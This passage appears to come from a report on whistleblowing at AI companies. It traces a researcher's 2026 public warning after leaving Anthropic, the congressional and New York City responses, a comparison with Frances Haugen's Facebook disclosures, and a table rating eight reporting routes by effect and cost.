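Jacob Coxon went public with his concerns on 8 September 2026, when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He had worked as a researcher at the two companies for three years. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

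Two of his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Anthropic isn't known to have punished either man, so some of its staff can evidently criticise the company in public and keep their jobs, at least when expressing a general opinion.

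Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his equity. Its value is unknown, and he may not have earned much of it yet, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. It is also unclear whether he had raised his concerns with managers first.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would propose a pause on advanced AI, and Ruben Gallego suggested a select committee. Some members were unconvinced, and a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that extreme predictions like Coxon's usually damage the credibility of the people who make them.

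The proposal with the best chance came from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Semafor reported that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that sources considered this bill the only viable option before 2027. The senators were working on it before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, Whitford (2026) had already reported Klobuchar's promise that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks immediately after the August recess. The resignation may have added urgency, but it can't have been the bill's origin, although LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, described it as the main motivation.

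The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and to let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, a bill passed in response to a whistleblower could have removed some of California's protections for other whistleblowers.

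In early December, the main federal bills on frontier AI were still waiting for Congress to act. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their own bill. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

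Coxon's warning had more influence on what people discussed. On 16 September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's AI incidents as reasons for binding safety standards. But the coalition left whistleblower protections out of its minimum demands and mentioned them only as something else Congress should consider.

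Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City's council, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, and he confirmed that he would testify. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. An internal complaint can't create this kind of pressure. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers part of any penalty that resulted from their reports, much as Beri and Baker recommend. The council isn't known to have passed it by early December.

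No company decision can be traced to Coxon with any confidence. Altman's promise to give outside evaluators more access came four days after the posts, but the Hugging Face break-in had already given him a strong reason to make it. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei shared an essay calling for federal regulation of AI. But Amodei had been asking for regulation well before Coxon resigned.

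Three months is a short time to judge a public warning, because legislation often takes years. But Coxon's posts also gave officials little to act on, because he described what AI developers believed and where he thought the race was heading without publishing a document or identifying a broken rule. The engineer with the unfinished safety checks would reach far fewer people, but she could tell a regulator which test to ask about.

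### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the SEC and The Wall Street Journal, and later testified to legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Journalists could quote Facebook's own researchers on the harm that Instagram did to some teenage girls, so the company couldn't dismiss the story as one former employee's opinion.

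Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram on 27 September 2021, about two weeks after the newspaper's series began. The pause was a change of decision, but legislators and state attorneys general had been criticising the plan for months.

AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping two laws, the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. It may be fair to say she shaped them, since legislators questioned her while both texts were under discussion. But the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, before anyone outside Facebook had seen her documents. Those legislators already had a bill and needed evidence, whereas Coxon gave Congress a reason to worry when its members had no agreed text and six weeks of campaigning ahead of them.

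The Meta chatbot story of 2025 followed the same course on a smaller scale. The source was anonymous, but the document could be checked, and Meta confirmed that it was authentic. This suggests that the effect of a public disclosure depends more on the employee's evidence than on the size of her audience. Going public also carries more legal risk. Haugen's reports to the SEC had legal protection that her dealings with the newspaper largely lacked.

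### Eight routes and three tests

The table below applies the three tests of effectiveness to each route. "Missing" marks cells for which no good evidence exists. The other cells usually rest on one or two cases, most of them well known because something went wrong.

| Route | Changed a decision | Left a usable record | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or executive | Sometimes, as when Google's privacy staff cut off Dragonfly's data. The number of quiet successes is missing | Only if someone wrote the complaint down | From nothing to dismissal. The typical cost is missing |
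| Reporting channel | Missing for AI companies. In other industries, heavier use goes with fewer lawsuits | Probably, if the employee keeps the case number | Missing |
| Memo to the board | Yes, for less than a week, when OpenAI's directors removed Altman | Yes. Sutskever's memo became a court exhibit | Sutskever kept his stake. Aschenbrenner lost his job, for disputed reasons |
| Approved outside evaluator | Missing. OpenAI's pilots have not yet produced findings | Yes, if the evaluator can confirm what the employee said | OpenAI dismissed two researchers after disputes over such contacts |
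| Joint letter | Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 but accepted new military work in 2026 | It shows who agreed, with few specific facts | Low for most people who signed. Long-term effects are missing |
| Regulator | Possibly, in the case of Tesla's recall | Yes, though the public may not see it | Krupski won in court but was still out of work |
| Press, with documents | Yes. Meta revised its chatbot rules, and Facebook paused Instagram for children | Yes | Missing for Meta's anonymous source. Haugen had already left Facebook |
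| Public warning without documents | None known after Coxon's resignation | It has a date but few facts to check | Coxon gave up his job and his equity |
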